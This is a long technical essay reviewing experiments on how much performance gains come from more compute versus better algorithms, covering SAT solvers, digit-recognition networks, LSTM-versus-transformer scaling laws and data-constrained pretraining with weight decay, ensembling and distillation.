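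Some frozen solvers gained much more from the new computer than others. Siege solved two and a half times as many problems as before, while Grasp solved only three more. Fichte and colleagues also tested a set of solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style, so that differences in programming skill wouldn't obscure differences between algorithms. Knuth's plain DPLL solver solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one, while his CDCL solver went from 31 to 98. When a separate program simplified the formulas first, the DPLL solver solved 45 on the new computer.

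MiniSat from 2008 is the best example of improvement from hardware alone. It solved 84 problems on the 1999 computer and 178 on the 2019 one, not far below the newest solvers. Siege, from 2003, solved only 93 on the 2019 computer. Apparently, some of the important ideas for these problems were still missing in 2003 but were in place by 2008, and most of the gains after that came from faster machines.

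New solvers can also depend on new hardware. MapleSat19 won the main competition of 2019 and solved the most problems on the modern computer, but it came last of the three new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues were not sure why, but they suspected, among other things, that its developers had tuned it heavily to modern machines, which is the adaptation that Christiano was trying to measure.

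The contest covered a fairly small increase in compute. The 2019 processor's clock ran about six times faster than the 1999 processor's. The newer processor also did more per tick, but the solvers used only one core. Fichte and colleagues warn that other problems or solvers might give a different result.

In a broader comparison that gave old solvers more time, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The SAT Museum*, ran competition winners from 1992 to 2022 on the same 2016 hardware, with 5,000 seconds per problem. With minor exceptions, newer solvers did better on all six sets of problems, including one from 2002. Developers tune their solvers on problems from recent competitions, but this is unlikely to explain the better results on the 2002 set. A bigger concern, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they all organise or enter these competitions and so have an interest in showing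 progress. The hardware may also have favoured solvers from its own era.

### A plain neural network on a graphics card

Around 2010, many researchers thought that plain neural networks with many layers weren't worth training. Backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each weight, sends a correction signal back through the layers. The signal tends to shrink along the way, so the early layers hardly learn. Researchers got around this with special architectures or a separate round of training for each layer.

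Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, asked whether plain neural networks failed or just needed more training. They trained five networks, with two to nine hidden layers, on the 60,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST training set. The best network had 12 million weights and misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits (0.35%). It took nearly five days to train on a graphics card, which was about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. Without the card, training would have taken about six months.

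The previous records were 0.39% and 0.40%, both from more complicated methods. The difference between 35 mistakes and 39 could easily be due to chance, although Cireşan and colleagues call their result significantly better. A safer comparison is with a smaller plain network from 2003, which made about 70 mistakes. The experiment shows that a method many had given up on could match the best published results once it had enough compute. It doesn't show which method was best on equal machines, because the rival methods set their records without this hardware.

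The result depended on altering the training images as well as on faster hardware. Before each pass through the images, the researchers rotated, stretched and warped them slightly to imitate the small movements of a writer's hand. The network therefore rarely saw the same image twice, and they credit this with its success on new digits despite its 12 million weights. The warping technique dates from 2003, so with the methods known that year, a fortyfold increase in speed would probably have been enough for this result. A project limited to 1980s methods would have lacked a way to turn 60,000 images into an almost endless supply.

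Cireşan and colleagues suggested that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms, but added that the most successful future methods would combine the two. A year later, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) described one such method. It pooled the answers of several networks, each trained on differently preprocessed images, and beat all earlier published methods.

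### The 1989 digit reader, rebuilt

In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits from postal codes, one of the first practical uses of backpropagation. It had 9,760 parameters, and training it on 7,291 small images took three days on a workstation. In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it and trained it on a laptop in 90 seconds, about 3,000 times faster.

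The original network misread 102 of 2,007 test digits, and Karpathy's copy misread 82. The difference isn't a benefit of speed. The original images appear to be lost, so he used shrunken MNIST digits instead, and he had to guess some details of the design. He also tried simply training the network for longer, which didn't help much. He then changed the techniques and the amount of data separately:

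| Version | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|
| 1989 method | 82 |
| Later techniques, same data | 32 |
| 1989 method, seven times more data | 54 |
| Later techniques and more data | 24 |

Most of the improvement from later techniques came from two of them. Shifting the training images by up to a pixel, along with more passes through the data, cut the mistakes from 72 to 43. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it can't rely too heavily on any one of them, then helped bring them down to 32. Together, the new techniques made training take about four times as long. On the 1989 workstation that would have meant twelve days instead of three. LeCun's team could have trained for that long but didn't know the techniques.

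Training on more data did require more compute. Karpathy made 100 passes through 50,000 images. That was about 30 times as many training steps as in the original run, and it would have taken the old workstation around three months. Somebody would also have had to label the extra images by hand.

Karpathy kept the network about the same size throughout, which limits what the experiment shows about a sudden increase in compute. A network of 9,760 parameters can't make use of 3,000 times more compute if it has already learned nearly everything it can from 7,291 images. He thought further progress would take a larger network, and therefore a bigger computer. Cireşan's network had over 1,000 times as many weights and trained on warped images, so extra compute helped it much more.

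### Faster computers as a way to find better methods

Karpathy could try an idea and see the result a few minutes later. Each training run took 90 seconds, so he could fit 960 into a day, while the 1989 workstation would have needed almost eight years for that many. He also knew which ideas to try, because other researchers had spent three decades using ever faster machines to find out which ones worked. Stockfish's developers similarly test each change to the program with thousands of fast games. Part of the apparent improvement in software in the chess comparisons comes from those games.

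In Kokotajlo's story, researchers have several years to experiment like this, so the results of running old programs on new machines probably understate what the researchers would achieve. In the strict version, only automatic search could find better methods, and the fairy's machines would be very good at that. A workstation a trillion times faster could train the 1989 network almost four million times a second, and a program could vary the training recipe a little each time and keep whatever worked best. The program would need many more labelled digits to judge the results, because with only 2,007 test images, the best score among millions of recipes would be partly due to luck.

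## Experiments that compare how fast methods improve with compute

Researchers can train a method at many sizes and fit a scaling law to see how quickly its error falls as compute grows. Running an old program on a newer computer gives only a couple of points on that curve. A method that loses to its rivals today could beat them with a trillion times more compute if its error falls faster than theirs.

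### When the worse method catches up

Suppose two methods, A and B, have the same loss floor. With compute C, A's reducible error is a·C^(-α) and B's is b·C^(-β). If β is larger than α, B improves faster. The two errors are equal when C^(β-α) = b/a, so the curves cross at

C* = (b/a)^(1/(β-α)).

A is better below C* and B is better above it.

Let f(C) be the compute-equivalent gain of B over A when A uses compute C. B then reaches A's error with C/f(C), which means that a·C^(-α) = b·(C/f(C))^(-β). Solving for f gives

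f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1-α/β).

If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If they differ, it keeps changing as compute grows.

In an invented example with α = 0.05 and β = 0.06, B now needs ten times as much compute as A, so anyone comparing the two today would reasonably drop B. The gain is 0.1 today and grows as the sixth root of compute. After compute grows by six orders of magnitude, the gain reaches 1 and the methods are level. After twelve, it reaches 10, so A needs ten times as much compute as B.

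The same reversal is much smaller when measured by error. B's reducible error is about 15% higher than A's today and 13% lower with twelve orders of magnitude more compute. The crossing point is also very sensitive to the exponents. If β is 0.055 instead of 0.06, B needs eleven orders of magnitude more compute to catch up, and if β is 0.05 it never does. An error of a few thousandths in an exponent can therefore change whether a method is predicted to catch up.

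### LSTMs and transformers

The best-studied example is the switch from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory) network reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary. A transformer, introduced in 2017, compares each token directly with the earlier ones.

*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) compared LSTMs and transformers trained to predict the next moments of sound in 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands. LSTMs did better at small sizes, but transformers improved faster with compute. Their reducible error fell as compute to the power -0.197, against -0.167 for LSTMs. With those exponents, the ratio of the compute an LSTM needs to what a transformer needs for the same error grows about 1.4-fold with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, or nearly 70-fold over twelve orders of magnitude.

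Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran a similar comparison on web text. Their transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and their LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. They tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each kind of network, subtracted an assumed loss floor of 1.9, and fitted these curves for the reducible loss:

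- LSTM: 39.7·C^(-0.067)
- transformer: 86.2·C^(-0.093)

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. Extending the curves to the compute that leading models used in 2017 gives a ratio of about 77.

This fits reasonably well with a cruder estimate in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), which used translation results from the original transformer paper. The base transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train and did at least as well at English-to-German translation as a combination of older networks that took 7.7 × 10^19, about 23 times as much. At English-to-French, a larger transformer did about as well as a combination that took about 50 times as much. But these comparisons involve different networks trained by different teams, so they can't show how the gain changes with scale.

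### Refinements with a roughly constant gain

Most later changes to the transformer look quite different. Gundlach and colleagues tested several of them one at a time in a model with 3.6 million parameters. A newer activation function reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, a newer positional encoding by 1.44, and a better arrangement of the normalization steps by 1.87. The choice of learning rate schedule made less than a 5% difference.

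These gains don't multiply. If they did, undoing all four changes at once would have made the transformer 3.55 times less efficient, but it became only 1.33 times less efficient. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, predicts a 21.7-fold total gain at a loss of 5.3, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Removing one part from a design tuned around it exaggerates how much that part contributed. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in the Model T.

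The transformer had an exponent of 0.089 without these refinements and 0.093 with them. Gundlach and colleagues treat the difference as negligible, which is fair over the range they consider. Extrapolating the fitted curves to 10^35 FLOP gives the refinements a sevenfold advantage, which is still tiny compared with a factor of a trillion.

A team at the University of Chicago ran similar tests on a larger model, a 165-million-parameter (approximately) version of GPT-2. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post in Epoch AI's newsletter, reports that three refinements that help at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times. One of the three, FlashAttention, does the same arithmetic but moves less data to and from memory. It therefore saves time but not FLOP, and would matter little if compute suddenly grew by orders of magnitude. Multi-query attention,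 which saves memory in large models, gave no gain in training.

Sanderson and colleagues, who describe the same experiments in more detail, call refinements like the first three "compute-independent" and methods like the transformer "compute-dependent". The compute-dependent methods they tested did worse than the baseline in the smaller models but matched it in the larger ones. One would expect this pattern if the methods were about to overtake the baseline at still larger sizes, but it comes from only two model sizes, and they relied partly on published results to classify the methods.

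### How to divide compute between model and data

A gain can also grow with scale when researchers change only how they split the compute between a larger model and more text.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) recommended spending most of any added compute on model size, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. With 100 times more compute, the model becomes 29 times larger and trains on 3.5 times more text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers concluded from experiments with Chinchilla and many other models that model size and training text should grow about equally, so 100 times more compute means a model ten times larger and ten times more text. Later work traced the 2020 recommendation to the use of small models, the omission of some parameters from the count, and the way the learning rate rose at the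 start of each run.

To estimate what the mistake cost, Gundlach and colleagues took DeepMind's fitted loss as the truth:

L = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The exponents 0.34 and 0.28 stay the same whichever way one divides the compute. Under Kaplan's rule, however, D grows so slowly that the second term soon dominates, and making the model larger hardly helps. The table shows how this compares with the gain from replacing LSTMs, with both calculated from the fitted formulas:

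| Compute used with the older method | Gain from replacing an LSTM with a transformer | Gain from replacing Kaplan's split with Chinchilla's |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 7 | 2.6 |
| 10^18 FLOP | 26 | 1.1 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 94 | 1.2 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 650 | 7 |
| 10^35 FLOP | 1.5 million | 3.6 million |

The two splits are almost equally good between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, so researchers working at that scale were unlikely to notice the problem. At 10^35 FLOP, Kaplan's split would waste all but about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. That is slightly worse than an LSTM would do with the same compute and a good split. The last row is an enormous extrapolation, but it suggests that a bad rule for dividing compute could cancel the whole benefit of a better network.

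This matters for the strict version of the thought experiment because Kaplan's rule was the published advice in 2020. Anyone following it would use 10^35 FLOP to train a model with about 10^20 parameters on only 10^14 tokens. Kokotajlo's GPT-7, with 10^17 parameters and 10^17 tokens, would do much better, though by DeepMind's formula it would still use about 20 times more compute than necessary. In the loose version, starting with Kaplan's rule would hardly matter, because researchers with the fairy's machines could try many splits between parameters and tokens in an afternoon.

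### Why a few big changes can look like steady progress

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues extended their own curves to the compute of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. Replacing LSTMs with transformers contributed a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla split a factor of 3.7, which together make up 88% of that gain when measured in orders of magnitude. Everything else they included contributed a factor of 2.6, mostly from their estimate for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

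Steven Byrnes explains in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) how measuring progress against an older method can mislead people. Suppose transformers are N times more efficient than LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 10N times more efficient at the scale of 2025. If everyone switches to transformers in 2018 and then only builds larger ones, a comparison with LSTMs shows a further tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though nobody has invented anything since the switch. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar case, in which the measured rate of progress is 63% a year against LSTMs and zero against ordinary transformers. Effective compute has the same problem because it also depends on the reference method.

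Byrnes, who says he is no expert, thinks that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have made training less than ten times more efficient, not counting the transformer itself or developments he treats separately, such as better data. As a check, he looks at nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about 600 times less to train. He suggests that the saving might combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from better use of the chips and 8 from better data. He chose these guesses to fit the total, but they show that the saving doesn't require dozens of large inventions.

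A comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* questions whether Gundlach and colleagues tested enough methods. It lists many techniques from recent Chinese models that the experiments left out, including new optimisers and more elaborate mixtures of experts. Many of these appeared after 2023, where the study stops. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that the gain from mixtures of experts grows with compute. It cites one estimate of a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another of a twentyfold gain at 10^20. The estimates differ on the size of the gain, but in both it rises with compute.

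Better data may matter more than the algorithms either side lists. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the results on ten fairly easy sets of questions, because losses on different collections aren't comparable. Newer recipes gave a gain of 3.7 and newer data a gain of 12. They suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, since a large model can learn from some low-quality text without much harm.

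These estimates imply that the date at which ideas are frozen matters a great deal. Someone restricted to the transformers and data of 2019 would lose a factor of perhaps 40 or 100 in compute efficiency, which is small compared with a ten-billion-fold increase in compute. If they were restricted to LSTMs, the loss would keep growing as compute increased.

### How far the curves can be trusted

At six FLOP per parameter per token, the largest LSTM run took about 10^17 FLOP. The fit starts at 10^16, so the LSTM's exponent is estimated from roughly one order of magnitude of compute, and 10^35 is eighteen orders of magnitude beyond the largest run. Even the gain of 29 seems to involve some extrapolation, since the fitted LSTM curve doesn't reach a loss of 4.4 until nearly 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) objected to an earlier version of the study because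 it extrapolated over five orders of magnitude, and cautioned against relying heavily on a single paper.

Gundlach and colleagues put the gain up to 2023 at 6,930-fold in their ICML conference abstract, about twice their latest figure of 3,360-fold. Their sensitivity test makes the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger while keeping the curves at their measured values at 10^16 FLOP, and the gain then ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

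A wrong loss floor also distorts the exponents. If the true floor is E and researchers subtract E' instead, the slope they measure is

α' = α·R/(R + E - E')

where R is the true reducible loss. Suppose they subtract 0.3 too much. When R is 2.5, about the lowest value for which Gundlach and colleagues compared the two networks, the exponent comes out 14% too high. When R is 0.5, it comes out two and a half times too high. The small runs are therefore fairly forgiving, and Gundlach and colleagues found that assuming floors from 1.6 to 2.2 changed their results relatively little.

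The floor matters far more at high compute. At 10^35 FLOP, the curves predict a reducible loss of about 0.18 for the LSTM and 0.05 for the transformer. Published estimates of the floor for similar web text range from 1.68 to 2.01, a spread of 0.33, which is larger than either predicted reducible loss.

It would be worse if LSTMs had a higher floor than transformers. Both studies found about the same floor for the two kinds of network, which suggests that the floor depends on the data, but small runs can't rule out a modest difference. If the LSTM floor were 0.3 higher, no amount of compute would get LSTMs past what a transformer achieves with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The compute-equivalent gain would become infinite, much as Christiano thought that the chess algorithms of the 1990s couldn't reach the standard of 2015 on any hardware.

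Other errors could make LSTMs look worse than they are. Gundlach and colleagues used a single layer because their LSTMs did worse with two at every size they tried. But Droppo and Elibol found that their LSTMs worked best with one layer for every 256 units of width, so a very large LSTM would probably need many layers. Researchers have also spent hardly any time learning how to scale LSTMs, compared with years for transformers. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might close some of the gap.

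*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that xLSTM, a redesigned descendant of the LSTM, achieves a lower loss than transformers for the same compute. The redesign needed new ideas, so it doesn't help a project that can't change its methods. Still, the result suggests that reading text one token at a time isn't what held LSTMs back.

Some methods also scale worse than they first appear to. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped at low compute but hurt at high compute. A small experiment can therefore make a method look better or worse than it would at large scale, and the only remedy is to measure how fast the method improves over as wide a range of compute as the budget allows.

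### Whether lower loss means useful skill

All these curves predict loss, which is an average over every token in the test text. Two networks with the same loss can be good at different things. One might store more facts, while the other makes better use of text from a page earlier.

That difference is likely to matter here, because Gundlach and colleagues tested on passages of 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words. An LSTM must compress all the text it has processed into a fixed-size summary, which is much easier for a hundred words than for a long contract or computer program. The transformer's advantage on long texts could therefore be larger than the loss on short passages suggests.

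The curves also leave out training after the first stage, when developers turn a text predictor into an assistant using human feedback and problems with checkable answers. Forethought thinks this later training probably helps large models much more than small ones, because a model has to succeed occasionally before a reward can reinforce what it did. But it calls the evidence inconclusive, and nobody has published a clean curve of compute-equivalent gain for this stage.

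### A researcher in 2016 with a trillion times more compute

Before the transformer, a leading translation system took nearly 10^20 FLOP to train. In Kokotajlo's story, that becomes about 10^32. If we take the fitted curves at face value, an LSTM trained with 10^32 FLOP would have the same loss as a modern transformer trained with 5 × 10^26, which is about what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. If the gap between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller, the equivalent transformer compute ranges from about 4 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^27 FLOP. A project with 10^35 FLOP could train an LSTM to match a transformer trained with about 7 × 10^28, which is more than any published estimate for a real model.

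So the LSTM would waste more than 99.999% of the extra compute and might still reach the loss of a recent frontier model. I find this the most useful result of the comparison, though it is only as reliable as an extrapolation over about fifteen orders of magnitude. A method can become very good in absolute terms even if it falls far behind its rivals when given the same compute.

A machine that did every operation a trillion times faster would also largely remove one of the LSTM's practical handicaps. During training, an LSTM has to process tokens one after another, whereas a transformer can process all the tokens in a passage at once, which suits chips that do many operations in parallel. The fitted curves don't include this handicap because they count FLOP, not hours.

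In the loose version of the story, researchers would soon move on from LSTMs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used in two leading open models and added up the compute used in the published experiments behind each. The experiments in the original transformer paper used 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, less than that one older translation system did. About half of the innovations would have fitted under a limit equal to GPT-2's training compute. These totals leave out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale, so the real amounts were higher.

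Barnett's figures seem to conflict with Josephson's claim that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as developing a method. A small experiment was enough to produce the transformer and show that it beat earlier translation models, but much larger experiments were needed to show that its lead would keep growing.

Forethought argues that more compute makes such methods easier to recognise. At a scale where a good transformer is 1,000 times more efficient than an LSTM, a badly built one might still be 100 times more efficient, which would be obvious. The fitted curves imply that the transformer would be about 200,000 times more efficient at 10^32 FLOP. Researchers in 2016 already had the idea of letting a network attend to earlier words, and they might well have found the transformer sooner if they could have easily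 run experiments at such large scales.

They would have run short of text much sooner than compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the best ratio for transformers according to DeepMind's results, a run of 10^32 FLOP would need about 2 × 10^16 tokens, some 60,000 times as many as GPT-3 trained on.

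## Experiments with plentiful compute and a fixed amount of data

A sudden increase in compute would bring no new text, so most of the extra compute would have to go into learning more from text that already exists. Researchers have tested how well current methods do this by training on a small, fixed set of text with far more compute than usual.

### How much text is missing

At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^35 FLOP would train a model with 3 × 10^16 parameters on 6 × 10^17 tokens. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion (3 × 10^14) tokens, with a likely range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The run would need about 2,000 times that estimate. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at 3% a year, while training compute grows fourfold each year.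 At 3% a year, the stock of text would take about 250 years to reach the size the run needs.

The whole stock of text would be enough for a training run of about 3 × 10^28 FLOP, about 50 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Scaling from there to 10^35 FLOP would increase compute by more than six orders of magnitude, with no new text to train on.

### Why more passes and larger models stop helping

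One obvious response is to train on the same text several times. The first few passes work almost as well as new text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues in which up to four passes were close to lossless. In their formula, each repeat is worth a little less than the one before, so U tokens read E times are worth

D' = U + U·R·(1 - e^(-(E-1)/R))

tokens of fresh text. R sets how slowly the value fades, and they estimated it at about 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 fresh ones, and no number of passes is worth more than 16. Even 16 times the world's usable text would leave the 10^35 run short by a factor of about 120.

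The formula is also too optimistic, because it implies that another pass over the data never makes a model worse. Kim and colleagues gave their models only 200 million tokens of web text, which made it practical to use thousands of times the usual compute for that much data. With too many passes, a model with 300 million parameters began to do worse on text it hadn't seen. It was overfitting, or improving on the training text by memorising details that don't recur elsewhere.

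Larger models didn't help much either. Even when Kim and colleagues tuned the number of passes and the learning rate separately for each size, making the model about ten times larger lowered the loss by less than 0.1. The largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, did worse than one with 600 million.

The remedy was an old technique called weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. A weight stays large only if the examples keep pushing it up, so the network tends to keep patterns that recur and lose those that appear in only one passage. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that the best value was 0.8 for their smallest model and 3.2, about 30 times the usual setting, for their two largest. With these values, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, even though the largest had 140 times as many parameters as it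 would have under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

Someone who ran the standard recipe at full scale would have wrongly concluded that the method had stopped working. They could have fixed it without any new idea by searching for the best settings at each model size. When Kim and colleagues reused the smallest model's weight decay for the larger ones, the loss no longer fell steadily with size. The public logs of their paper, *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cover about 2,000 training runs, which a computer a trillion times faster would finish almost at once.

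### Ranking methods by their loss floors

For 200 million tokens and well-chosen weight decay, Kim and colleagues fitted the curve

L(N) = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the model roughly halves the reducible loss, a much faster improvement than DeepMind's exponent of 0.34 for model size implies. But a model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 of the floor, so making it a trillion times larger would gain less than 0.04.

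Researchers normally compare two methods by the loss each reaches with the same compute, which can mislead when compute is about to become plentiful. Suppose method X has a loss of 3.4 + 0.1/C and method Y a loss of 3.2 + 0.6/C, where C is compute in multiples of today's run. X is better today, at 3.5 against 3.8, but with ten times more compute Y is better, at 3.26 against 3.41, and X never catches up. Kim and colleagues therefore rank methods by their floors, the losses they approach as compute grows (3.4 for X and 3.2 for Y). When two power laws have the same floor, the point where they cross depends on tiny differences in their exponents, but a method with a clearly lower floor will have the lower loss given enough compute, whatever the exponents are.

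By this standard, the best use of extra compute was to train an ensemble of several models separately, each from a different random starting point, and average their scores for the next token.

| Recipe for 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, best size and number of passes | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, as model size goes to infinity | 3.43 |
| Ensemble of 300-million-parameter models, as their number goes to infinity | 3.34 |
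| The same, with settings chosen for large ensembles | 3.27 |
| Ensemble, as both the number and the size of the models go to infinity | 3.17 |

A loss of 3.75 corresponds to guessing among about 43 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.17 to guessing among about 24. Three models with 300 million parameters each, combined, achieve a lower loss than the 3.43 that a single model approaches at infinite size.

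One theory of why ensembles help, which Kim and colleagues take from Allen-Zhu and Li, is that the data often contain several clues to the right answer and a single network tends to learn only one. Networks that start from different random weights learn different clues, and averaging their outputs combines them. This fits another finding, that each member of a large ensemble should overfit slightly. Doubling the passes over the data and halving the weight decay made each member worse but improved the ensemble.

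The floors in the table aren't equally reliable. The estimate of 3.43 varied by at most 0.02 when Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds. The estimate of 3.17 depends on two extrapolations. They fitted a curve to ensembles of up to five models at each of four model sizes, then fitted another curve through the four resulting floors. The best ensemble they trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and needed roughly 10^20 FLOP if each model made 16 passes over the data. The usual recipe would use about 10^16 FLOP on 200 million tokens, so this part of the experiment covers about four of the twelve orders of magnitude in the hypothetical increase, with the data held fixed.

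### What a fivefold gain in data efficiency is worth

Kim and colleagues also express the gains as data efficiency, which is how many times as much text the usual recipe would need to reach the same loss. Data efficiency is 5.17 times at the loss floor of 3.17, 3.75 times for the best ensemble they actually trained, and 2.29 times with strong weight decay alone. The gains were similar with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens.

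If the factor of five still held for the world's 300 trillion usable tokens, they would work as well as about 1.5 × 10^15 tokens used with the usual recipe. The 10^35 run needs nearly 400 times that many. Better use of the text would thus supply less than one of the three missing orders of magnitude.

The shortage looks much less serious when measured by loss. Kim and colleagues found that loss falls with data at about the same rate for all their recipes, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24, towards a floor of 1.89 to 1.96. Extending those curves to 300 trillion tokens leaves a reducible loss of roughly 0.065 for the usual recipe and 0.045 for the best one. The gap between the two recipes shrinks from 0.58 at 200 million tokens to 0.02. DeepMind's 2022 formula similarly predicts that going from 300 trillion fresh tokens to the full 6 × 10^17 would lower the loss by only about 0.03.

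That is less reassuring than it sounds, because a skill that matters in one document out of a million hardly affects the average loss, yet may be exactly what someone wants from a very large model. Kim and colleagues also extrapolated a long way. They fitted each data curve to four points between 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and 300 trillion is nearly 200,000 times the largest of these. They warn that the curves are bound to be noisy.

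### Fitting the gains into a small model

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one. Kim and colleagues avoided this with distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the output of a better "teacher". They had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text without a prompt, mixed that text with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on the mixture.

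The ensemble had a loss of 3.32, the student 3.36, and the best single model of the student's size trained without distillation 3.57. The student therefore kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over that single model at an eighth of the ensemble's size. Its loss was also below 3.43, the limit that single models approached as they grew larger, so that limit came from the training recipe and not from the text or from small networks.

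More surprisingly, a student taught by a single model of its own size did better than its teacher. In other experiments, models got worse when they trained on text written by models, but Kim and colleagues avoided this by keeping the real text in the mixture. The synthetic text contains no new facts about the world, but it gives the student many more examples of what the teacher learned from the real text.

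They then tested the models on three sets of fairly easy questions about science and everyday physics, which they hadn't looked at while choosing their methods. The best ensemble beat the best model trained with the usual weight decay by more than 9% on average. The best distilled model, with 300 million parameters, beat a model of the same size trained with the usual weight decay by about 7%. Lower loss brought more correct answers here, but these tests give little evidence of how the models would do at the difficult work required of a transformative system.

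A further test continued training Llama 3.2, an existing model with three billion parameters, on mathematical text. Eight models trained on four billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion tokens with the original settings. Kim and colleagues first reported this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. Part of the gain came from a smaller batch size (the amount of text per training step), which the model with more data didn't use. Kim and colleagues left the result out of the main text of their 2026 conference paper.

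Weight decay, ensembling and distillation were all known by 2016, when the Compute Fairy arrives in Kokotajlo's story. The transformer came later, but was known by 2020. These experiments are the closest anyone has come to a controlled test of his question for language models, because they apply old ideas to a fixed amount of text and change only the compute and the settings. More compute improved the results substantially, although the gains from each way of using it soon levelled off.

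### Later and larger runs

Two studies from October 2026 repeated and extended this work. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on one billion tokens, five times as many as the main 2025 experiment. Batch size was the most important setting. For the largest model, cutting it from 512 sequences to 64 lowered the loss from 3.12 to 2.98 and raised the best number of passes over the data from 8 to 20. Batches smaller than 64 did worse. A small batch gives a noisier estimate of how to change the weights, and the noise probably makes it harder for the model to memorise the text.

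Min improved the result further, to 2.95, mostly by cutting the documents into different sequences on each pass and applying weight decay to the part of the network that represents individual tokens. The largest model then kept improving for 32 passes, and the smallest (153 million parameters) for 240. Kim and colleagues had shown their models the same sequences in the same order on every pass, so lower floors were possible. Min also found that weight decay needed much less adjustment at the best batch size, so the factor of 30 isn't a general rule.

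Small batches make training slow, because they require more steps and each step has to wait for the previous one. Min extrapolates that a model with 70 billion parameters and ten trillion tokens of unique text would take more than 20 years to get close to its best result. A machine that does everything a trillion times faster would finish in under a millisecond. A trillion times more chips at today's speed would help much less, because extra chips can speed up a single step only so far. Real growth in compute has come partly from adding chips, so this is one respect in which the thought experiment is too optimistic.

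Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, used 100 million tokens and asked how to divide a given amount of compute between larger models, more passes and more ensemble members. They started from a scaling law that Lovelace and colleagues had published earlier that year, which adds a penalty for overfitting:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U·R)^β + P·(R-1)^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ

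Here N is the number of parameters, U the number of unique tokens and R the number of passes, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The last term is zero for a single pass and grows with more passes or a larger model. Under this law, the lowest loss was 3.35, at about 10^19 FLOP, and following the recipe with more compute raised the loss.

Baron and colleagues avoided this by adjusting the settings as they scaled up. In their fitted rule, doubling the passes calls for about 58% more weight decay, while doubling the unique text calls for about 45% less. Together with ensembling, this lowered the loss to 3.27 at 10^19 FLOP and below 3.20 at 10^20, and the loss kept falling with more compute. This is good evidence that the 2025 results weren't an accident of one setup, but it doesn't show whether they hold for large amounts of text, because the largest set in any of their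 experiments had 400 million tokens.

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* describes Slowrun, a competitive benchmark in which everyone trains on the same 100 million tokens with practically no limit on compute. Such contests should show which known methods make the best use of scarce text. But a 10^35 run could draw on about three million times more text, and nobody knows whether the same methods would work best at that scale.

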